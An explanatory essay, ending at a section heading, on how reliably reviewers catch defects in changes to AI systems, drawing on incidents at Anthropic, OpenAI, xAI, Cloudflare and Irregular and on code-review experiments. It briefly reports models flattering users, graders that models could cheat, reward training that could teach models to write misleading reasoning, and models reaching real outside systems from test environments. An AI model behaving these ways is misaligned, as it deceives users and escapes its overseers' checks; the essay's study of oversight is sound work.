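# How reliably people catch errors when they review changes to AI systems

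## Changes to AI systems, their review, and how its reliability is measured

Companies that build AI systems keep modifying them long after the first training run. Engineers add training tasks, rewrite the code that scores a model's answers, edit its standing instructions, adjust its settings and replace the software that runs it for users. Each of these modifications is a *change*. A *review* is a check of a change by someone other than its author before it takes effect. A *defect* is an error that the company would have corrected if anyone had known about it, which excludes sabotage and concealment because someone does know about those. An *escaped defect* is one that gets past the review process and reaches a training run or the public.

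OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, have published accounts of their own escaped defects. These accounts show the changes in unusual detail, but they are a skewed sample because they cover only errors that someone eventually found and the company chose to disclose.

### What developers change

Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The code or model that produces a rating is called a *grader*. Because the update follows the rating even when it doesn't match what the developer wanted, errors in a grader push the model towards behaviour the developer didn't want.

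OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. To train a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select, the company built a reward signal for playful style. An audit later showed that, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the signal tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The habit of using these words also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. One likely route was developers' reuse of a model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins among the examples for its next model, GPT-5.5.

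*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses a more serious error in reward code, which Anthropic had disclosed. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, the reward function received the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. People read that text for signs of intended misbehaviour. If it affects the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the text becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

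Other changes do not alter the trained model. A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before a conversation to instruct the model. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited most final responses to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but one evaluation in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after release. The same account says that in March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen, then reversed the change a month later after complaints. It is arguable whether this change was a defect, because the company had seen a slight loss of intelligence in tests and accepted it, and only later decided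 that this was the wrong tradeoff.

The serving software, which passes users' requests to the model and returns its answers, can also go wrong while the model stays the same. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was distributed then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The change caused harm only because the routing error was already there.

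Finally, developers change the evaluations they use to measure their models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each made from a past *pull request*, which is a code change that a programmer submits for approval, usually shown as the lines added and removed. A model passes a task if its solution passes the tests that came with the pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so many valid solutions fail. Such a defect misinforms the people who decide whether the model is ready for release, though it doesn't change the model itself.

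### What review consists of

Reading is the oldest form of review. Fagan published the first empirical evaluation of software inspection in 1976. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) contrasts his rigid procedure with today's practice, in which a colleague typically reads a pull request on screen, comments on it and approves it. Finding defects remains the main purpose of code review, though programmers also value it for spreading knowledge of the code.

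Nobody can read a whole training set, so people inspect samples. Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance that 100 random inputs include none of them is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier fault of the same type affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and at that rate the chance that 100 random samples include an affected one is below 1%. Redwood adds that the inspector would also have had to know that chains of thought did not belong in the reward function's input.

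A reviewer can also try out a candidate model. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk with each new model before launch and judge whether its behaviour feels right, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The last form of review is the approval of a release, which draws on these impressions, scores from automated evaluations, and results from a small group of users who have already tried the candidate. Unlike in the other forms, the person who decides may never look at the change itself, only at reports about it.

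### Four steps, each of which can fail

For a review to stop a defect, four things have to happen. Someone examines the change, notices the defect, reports it, and then someone with the authority to do so acts on the report. Suppose that reviewers examine the changes containing 95% of all defects, notice 60% of the defects in front of them, and report 90% of those they notice, and that the company acts on 90% of the reports. These are invented figures, and none of them looks alarming. The share of defects that the process stops is

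0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.46.

Out of 100 defects, 95 reach a reviewer, who notices 57 and reports about 51. About 46 are corrected, and the other 54 escape. These figures come from multiplying the rates for each step, which doesn't require the steps to be independent because each rate is a share of the defects remaining after the previous step. The first rate is *coverage*, the share of changes that a reviewer examines. It equals the share of defects that reach a reviewer only if people examine faulty changes as often as sound ones. Where quick, informal changes skip review and also contain more errors, coverage overstates the share of defects that reach a reviewer.

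The product also shows which improvements would help most. Examining every change would raise it from 0.46 to 0.49, while increasing the share of defects that reviewers notice from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.62. Even if reviewers noticed every defect in the changes they examined, a company that improved nothing else would stop only 77% of defects.

Review can fail at different stages. Early in 2026 Anthropic released a change meant to clear a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. Anthropic reports that several people and automated tools had reviewed the code without catching the bug. With OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and validate their doubts, some expert testers did say beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update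 anyway because the measurements looked good.

### Detection rates and the defects nobody counted

In the second step, the *detection rate* is the share of defects in the reviewed material that reviewers notice. A *false alarm* is a report of a defect where there is none. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that contain a defect. For example, at a prevalence of 2%, 20 of 1,000 changes are defective. If each of those has one defect, reviewers with a detection rate of 60% find 12. If they also raise a false alarm on 5% of the 980 sound changes, they raise 49 false alarms, and only 12 of their 61 reports are correct. They could find more of the 20 defects by reporting weaker suspicions, but they would also raise more false alarms. A detection rate is therefore hard to judge without the number of false alarms.

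The detection rate is also easy to confuse with other percentages, such as the share of review comments that point to defects. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft reported in 2015 that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and concluded that reviews often miss errors that should block a change. The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that this figure has no bearing on the detection rate, because reviewers comment on many things besides defects. At four comments per review, 15% would be 0.6 defect comments per review, which might be nearly all the defects in the code or a small fraction of them.

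Calculating a reviewer's detection rate requires knowing how many defects were present, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Fagan reported the percentage of total defects that inspection found, but in the field a total can include only defects discovered by the time of counting. If reviewers find 16 defects and users later run into 4, the detection rate appears to be 80%. If another 10 remain in code that users seldom reach, the true rate is 53%. Reviewers therefore look better when users overlook defects or the follow-up is short. Published detection rates come mostly from settings where researchers could avoid this problem.

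An organisation can measure how reliably reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, called *seeded defects*. If it plants 20 and reviewers find 12, the detection rate for those errors is 60%. Whether that rate holds for natural errors depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them, and people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Another way to measure how reliably reviewers catch errors is to re-examine approved material with more time, more people or better tools. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed a review in which three software experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 of the 500 tasks and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That percentage does not describe the whole set, because OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, and models are more likely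 to fail tasks with broken tests. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the set. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of flawed tasks that the original reviewers rejected.

A second review can also miss most of the errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, each peer-reviewed by expert mathematicians. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* from Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the previous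 350. The benchmark had grown in the meantime and the standard for an error may have shifted, so the gap between 5% and 42% is not due only to errors the second reviewers missed. The gap is still very large, and choosing the problems at random did not help reviewers notice the errors in them.

### Estimating the missed defects from the overlap

*Capture-recapture* estimates what fraction of the errors a reviewer caught, without planted errors or a later audit. Biologists devised it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what fraction of the population they caught the first time. Researchers brought the method into software inspection in 1992, according to the survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Two reviewers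 take the place of the two catches, and a defect that both find counts as a marked fish.

Say that Anna finds 12 defects in a document and Ben, working separately, finds 10, and that 6 defects are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, or half. If he found half of hers, he presumably found about half of everything, and since he found 10 there should be about 20 in all. As a formula, with *n₁* and *n₂* for the two counts and *m* for the overlap:

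N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, which leaves an estimated 4 that both missed. By this estimate, Anna found 60% of the defects, Ben found 50% and the pair found 80%. The calculation depends on knowing how many defects both of them found. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), an estimate made without a record of joint detections needs data from several inspected items, whereas capture-recapture can assess a single one.

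This result is rough because the counts are small. If Anna and Ben had found 5 defects in common, the formula would give 24 defects in total, with 7 missed. If they had found 7 in common, it would give about 17 in total, with 2 missed.

A larger sample would fix that, but not a blind spot that both reviewers share. The formula assumes *independence*, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the other's chance of a miss. Suppose the document contains 10 more defects that depend on code outside it, so neither Anna nor Ben could have seen them. Their lists stay the same and the formula still gives 20, but the true total is 30. They have missed 14 defects rather than 4, and their joint detection rate is 53%. A milder form of the problem arises whenever some defects are easier to spot than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, because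 the formula divides by the overlap. An overlap of 8 would suggest 15 defects with only one missed, so reviewers who think alike appear thorough. The formula can also overestimate the total if reviewers divide the work and have little chance to find the same defects.

In software, capture-recapture seems to underestimate the number of remaining faults more often than it overestimates it. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, state that the estimates come out too low and that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions. They proposed a correction based partly on past experience, and it improved the estimates in their experiment. For some time there was little other evidence either way. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) wrote that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with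 the actual number.

Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors if the same process selects what they review. In 2026 OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two parallel reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had selected. AI agents carried out one review, with a researcher making the final judgment, and teams of five engineers carried out the other. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review could have found a broken task among the 445 that the filter left out, and comparing their results would not reveal the omission.

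## Changes that no reviewer saw

A *failure of coverage* happens when a defective change takes effect without a reviewer examining it. In a *failure to notice*, a reviewer examines the change but misses the defect. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether perfect reviewers, who notice every defect in the changes they examine, would have caught the problem. They would have caught the bug in Anthropic's software for clearing old reasoning, because people read that code before release, but they could not catch a defect in a change that nobody sent them.

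Training reviewers or giving them more time does not help catch errors in changes that skip review. If those changes are hurried and error-prone, many defects can escape even when review coverage is high. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a month and reviews 950 of them. If 2% of the reviewed changes are defective, 19 defective changes reach a reviewer. If the other 50 are hurried edits and 20% of them are defective, another 10 defective changes skip review. Coverage is 95%, but only 19 of the 29 defective changes, or 66%, are reviewed.

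Coverage is also hard to measure. A company needs a list of all its changes to calculate it, and a change that skips review is likely to be missing from that list too. If the list comes from the review software, the calculated coverage will be 100% regardless of how many changes people make outside it.

### Three changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok, which also answers posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI removed the line once users had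 pointed it out. Nolan describes the episode as brief but gives no exact duration.

Babuschkin also wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first, which suggests the employee could choose whether to ask. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who wondered publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Another user replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, since xAI kept its prompts open and users had spotted the problem. But the users spotted it in a live product. Outside readers can help get a bad change removed sooner, but they can't replace someone who reads it before it takes effect.

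In the next incident, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service received remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. This time xAI said that it had a review process for prompt changes and that the process "was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company called the change unauthorised and gave no motive, so it may not have been an honest mistake. Even so, an employee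 in a hurry could also bypass a review process that can be circumvented on purpose.

xAI announced three controls, which IT-Online listed. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed. Only the added checks would increase coverage. Publication and monitoring help people find a bad change after it has taken effect.

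Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had reactivated deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

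It is hard to say whether the controls from May held. The check on prompt edits may have worked as xAI had promised but not applied here, because the old instructions came in through a change to code. xAI didn't say in its explanation whether anyone had reviewed that code. If someone had, the reviewer missed the problem, and the July incident doesn't belong with those of February and May. As for monitoring, xAI said that it observed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July. The 16 hours that began at 11 p.m. the night before ended at 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the first observation and the shutdown.

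Publishing instructions has a mixed record too. Czopek noted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Anyone could read that line, but it was still in place when the worst posts appeared. If it contributed to them, making it public did not prevent the harm. xAI's explanation was that old code had brought back harmful instructions. If that explanation is complete, reading the latest published edit would not have revealed the problem in advance.

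### Changes that arrive faster than anyone can read them

A colleague could have read the Grok edits in a minute. Software also makes changes automatically, too many for people to read them all. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites, and much of that traffic failed for about three hours on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file generated by software.

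The file belonged to a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. It listed the model's *features*, the traits of a request that the model uses for its estimate. Every five minutes a program queried a database for the features, wrote a new file and sent it to all the machines in the network. Cloudflare wanted the file to spread quickly because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

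At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the database's permissions. Users already had implicit access to some underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit so that Cloudflare could control it more finely. As a side effect, queries for a list of columns now also returned the columns in those tables. The program that built the feature file ran such a query, which named a table but not its database because whoever wrote it had assumed that the results would come from only one database. After the permission change, the program received the same columns again from the underlying tables and wrote them all into the file.

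The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but about 60 features were normally in use, so that number would have had to more than triple to exceed 200.

The engineers were updating the database gradually, so some of the five-minute files were good and others were bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and the company lost time pursuing that theory. At 14:24 it stopped the program, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. Some customers were still on an earlier version of the software, which did not crash. For them the model gave every request a score of zero, so those who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

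Cloudflare did not disclose whether anyone had reviewed the permission change. A reviewer would have found little wrong with it, because the defect was in a query that the change did not touch. The only check on the feature file was the memory limit. Cloudflare's systems generated a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day, with no author to submit them for approval. Cloudflare also trusted the file because it came from its own systems. One remedy it announced was to treat configuration files it generates as cautiously as files from users. An automatic check on these files could have rejected one with duplicate entries and kept the previous file in use.

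Reviewers can also fall behind on changes that people make. Anthropic's training uses reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with a setting to work in and a grader. By spring 2026 the company was producing them faster than its systems could vet them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and faulty environments arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments then in use, for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and graders that a model could cheat. Some of these problems had not escaped review, because Anthropic says that reviewers had sometimes seen a warning and dismissed it. After the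 freeze, every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter a training run, so a backlog would delay training instead of letting unchecked environments through.

### A set-up that each company left to the other

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer tests a model's capabilities by letting it attack practice systems. These systems normally have no internet connection, so the model cannot affect anyone outside. In July 2026, Anthropic found that several of its evaluations had been connected to the internet all along, although the prompts told the model it had no access. The evaluations came from Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had known about the connection.

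At first, the earliest case Anthropic reported was from April. In September it disclosed a case from January, which it had found in August in transcripts that its search had missed. The fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic looked for it only because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found the first suspicious transcripts that day. People who knew what to look for found evidence of the fault within hours, so the long delay seems to have come mainly from nobody looking.

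It is less clear who was responsible for checking the connection. Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies, but said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but adds that some evaluations need controlled access to be realistic. An open connection was therefore not wrong in itself, and to catch the error someone would have had to compare the environment with what the customer expected. Neither company names a person or team responsible for doing so. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with its customers, which implies that the earlier process allowed the company and its customers to assume different things.

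Irregular's other customers did not check the connection any better. Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet during tests with Irregular, as Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). All three large developers relied on Irregular, and using a reputable outside supplier may have made each of them less inclined to test the connection for itself. Irregular was also under time pressure, typically with 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a model close to release.

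Both companies could have found the problem by reading the records of past runs, but they were unlikely to. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real outside systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular says the trouble usually came hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of simulated attacks that ordinary monitoring tools flag as suspicious. Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished.

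Checking the set-up would have been much easier. The connection was open whether or not a model used it, so someone could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the practice environment before the run. Anthropic lists validating all the routes to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It now asks the organisations that run such tests on its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process.

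When Irregular's engineers invent a company for a test, they usually check that no real company or website has the same name. In one evaluation, they checked but missed a little-known website whose domain matched. Irregular also points out that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was free when the engineers chose it may be taken by the time the test runs. A process that reviews only changes would not catch this, because the test itself has not changed. Irregular therefore intends to repeat the check before each run.

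### An inspection that depended on a record

Inspection is far stricter in aviation than in AI development, but work on an aircraft can still go uninspected. On 5 January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 flying as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its 2025 final report that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

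Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets next to it, and then closed it without the bolts. Boeing required workers to create a removal record before such a job. The record would have kept the job open until someone had reinstalled the parts and a quality inspector had checked them. Nobody created one, so Boeing's records didn't show that the plug had been opened or needed inspection.

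An inspector would probably have seen the missing bolts. A factory photograph, taken before other workers covered the area with interior panels, shows the closed plug with bolts missing from the visible positions. The NTSB accordingly put the main blame on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight for the removal process, rather than on its inspectors' ability to spot defects. It also criticised the written instruction for making it hard to tell when a job needed a removal record.

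Software teams have an advantage over Boeing's mechanics because version-control software automatically records every edit to the files it manages. If the review process starts from that record, an edit to those files is hard to lose track of. But the record covers only those files, so a permission that someone changes directly on a running database, or a network connection in a supplier's test environment, may leave no trace where reviewers look for work.

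### Rules that decide which changes need review

Few organisations can examine every change in depth, even when they have a complete list, so they need a rule for which changes get a full review. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and AI systems have each written such a rule, and all three leave the decision largely to the organisation making the change.

The oldest is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers nuclear power plants. Each plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment and the accidents it is designed to withstand. Under the wording adopted in 1999, the operator may change what the report describes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. In those cases, the operator must first obtain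 a licence amendment. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers, and another is the possibility of a type of accident that it doesn't cover. For changes that don't need an amendment, the operator keeps a written evaluation with its reasons and periodically sends the NRC a summary.

In practice, plant engineers begin with a shorter *screening*. They ask whether the change could adversely affect a function described in the safety report, and if the answer is no, they skip the evaluation against the eight criteria. The plant's own engineers still review the design of a change that is screened out. But an engineer who doesn't know that another system depends on the altered part will answer no in good faith. Cloudflare's permission change would have been easy to screen out, since it seemed only to spell out access that users already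 had.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review changes to medical devices that contain AI before manufacturers make them. Normally a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the law was amended in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies. Under FDA guidance, the plan should contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these modifications without a new application.

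Such a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a model regularly without waiting for the FDA each time, so the FDA reviews the test but not each change. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain software that detects tumours, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of scans does not fall. A retrained version passes, but it performs worse on images from a new type of scanner, which the set doesn't include. Because the manufacturer followed the plan, the FDA never reviews the change. A manufacturer can also misjudge whether the plan covers an update.

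The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a *substantial modification* as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count, an exemption similar to the FDA's plans. Most edits to a general chatbot's prompt would fall outside the rule, because the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, in areas such as hiring, credit or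 policing.

All three rules are partly circular, because whether a change needs a full review depends on its effects, and the review is how people find out what those effects are. The person who screens a change has to predict its effects with less time and information than a reviewer would have, and is often the change's author or a colleague of the author. The xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt in February thought the edit would help, and would presumably have said no if asked whether it could do harm.

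Screening is effectively a quick first review with its own detection rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are defective and that screeners send 300 changes to full review, including 15 of the 20. Even perfect reviewers would find only those 15, and the other 5 would take effect, recorded as needing no review. The reviewers' results would not include these 5 misses, a problem that also applied to the filter OpenAI used on SWE-Bench Pro.

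An organisation can avoid having to predict a change's effects by basing the rule on what the change touches. xAI promised a rule of this type in May 2025, when it said that every edit to the prompt would need a review, whatever its author expected it to do. Such a rule is easy to apply and software can enforce it, but it produces more reviews, many of them of trivial edits. It also has to cover the right changes. A rule about prompt edits does not cover old instructions that return through a code update. Where there are too many changes to review without screening, the organisation can at least measure how often screening goes wrong by fully reviewing a random sample of the changes that were screened out. NRC inspectors have long checked samples of plants' screening decisions for this reason.

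## How many errors reviewers find

Researchers have mostly used ordinary software to measure how often reviewers notice errors. They plant errors in code and count the reviewers who report them. In two such experiments, reviewers noticed about half of the errors on average, but the rate for individual errors ranged from 12% to 82%.

### Planted errors in small changes

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional programming, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change was about 140 lines of Java code with two planted errors. One was a *corner-case* bug, which causes trouble only for unusual inputs. The other was one of two security flaws, chosen at random for each volunteer.

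In one version, the program inserted text from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could type text that altered the command, a well-known trick called *SQL injection*. In the other, the program let an employee buy a negative number of extra holiday days and receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws come from not checking input, and they have similar fixes.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave each of 85 developers one of two short Java changes, each with three planted errors. They told the developers to find as many errors as possible, spend as little time as possible and ignore style. Some of the errors were corner-case bugs, and the others involved *null*, Java's term for a variable that should refer to data but is empty. A program that uses such a variable can crash. In the first change, the null value could come from another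 part of the program, which reviewers often assume has already checked for it.

The table gives the results for reviewers who had received no warning and saw no comments from other reviewers.

| Material | Planted error | Reviewers who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday program | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Holiday program | Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Holiday program | Corner-case bug | 76 of 146 (52%) |
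| First short change | Null value from elsewhere | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First short change | Corner-case bug | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second short change | Null value | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Second short change | Corner-case bug | 8 of 25 (32%) |

In total, the reviewers had 376 chances to notice an error and did so 182 times, or 48%. This average is a poor guide to how reviewers do in general, because the researchers chose the errors. Both teams ran trials beforehand to see how many people found them, and Spadini and colleagues treat a rate of around 50% as a sign that their bugs were neither too easy nor too hard. Experiments designed this way tend to produce a middling average, however many errors reviewers catch in real reviews.

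Volunteers were three times as likely to notice the SQL injection as the negative number, although both flaws were in plain view and had the same cause. Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to SQL injection being a well-known attack. A reviewer who has seen it in a textbook can recognise the pattern, but has to work out unaided that an employee might enter minus ten when buying days of holiday. The type of error doesn't reliably predict whether reviewers will find it either, since they found one corner-case bug 82% of the time and another 32% of the time.

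The choice of participants also affects these rates, in both directions. Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who entered no remark in the first review. This removed people who made no effort, along with anyone who read the code carefully and found nothing to report, which raises the measured rate. But the volunteers were reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and reviewers at a company might do better.

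### What reviewers have in mind

After the first reading, Braz and colleagues told the volunteers that the code contained a security flaw, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, which brought the total to 65 of the 80 volunteers whose code contained it, or 81%. Of the 52 who had missed the flaw involving a negative number, 7 now found it, for a total of 21 of 66, or 32%.

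People evidently missed the two flaws for different reasons. Many of those who overlooked the SQL injection knew about such attacks but weren't thinking about security. One volunteer reported looking mainly for good programming practices at first. Most of those who missed the negative number couldn't find it even when they were looking for a security flaw, and eight of them mistook the corner-case bug for the flaw they had been warned about.

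The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so rereading may account for some of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for much, because nobody reported the corner-case bug on the second reading. But people who had just heard about a security flaw had little reason to look for that bug.

Reviewers may not realise how selective their attention is. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on in code review, only 9 mentioned security. Once the researchers had brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. If a company asks its reviewers whether they check for some type of error, they could therefore say yes even if they don't.

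Reviewers can miss many security flaws even when they are looking for them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested security-focused reviews of web applications with SQL injection flaws. According to Braz and colleagues, the study's results indicate that the reviews were not very effective.

A comment from another reviewer can help developers find a second error of the same type. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, some developers saw a comment about one error before they reviewed a change that contained another like it. In the first change, 13 of 21 developers who saw a comment about a null error found the other null error, compared with 2 of 17 who didn't see the comment. In the second change, a comment about a corner-case bug had no clear effect, because reviewers already look for corner cases: 10 of 22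 developers found the other corner-case bug with the comment and 8 of 25 without it.

Spadini and colleagues expected comments to distract reviewers from other errors. They found no evidence of this, but their groups were too small to rule it out. In the first change, 67% of the developers who saw the comment about null found the unrelated corner-case bug, compared with 82% of those who saw no comment. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 38 people, but the comment could also have distracted some of them.

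### Where the error is

Reviewers also give less attention to some parts of a change than to others. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two unrelated errors in two files and had 106 participants review them, some in one order and some in the other. The order made no difference for one error, but the odds of finding the other (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers find an error in the first file, this reduction means 26% find it in the last.

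One of the researchers, Bacchelli (2022), described the two errors in a talk. The error that reviewers found equally often in either position was a missing "break", a simple slip like a spelling mistake. The other was a corner-case bug that took more attention and understanding to find. Reviewers who are getting tired or impatient may still spot an obvious slip, but they are more likely to miss errors that require them to work through the logic.

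The same pattern appears in ordinary work. Fregnan and colleagues also collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) re-analyzes their data and shows that the number of review comments falls by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first, and the tenth gets about a fifth as many. Later files might contain less that deserves a comment, but that can't explain the experiment's result, because the researchers moved the same faulty file from one position to the other.

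A file's position in a pull request is unrelated to how much harm an error in it could do. If a change touches ten files and the grader is in the last one, reviewers may check the code that determines the model's reward least carefully.

### Inspections by professional teams

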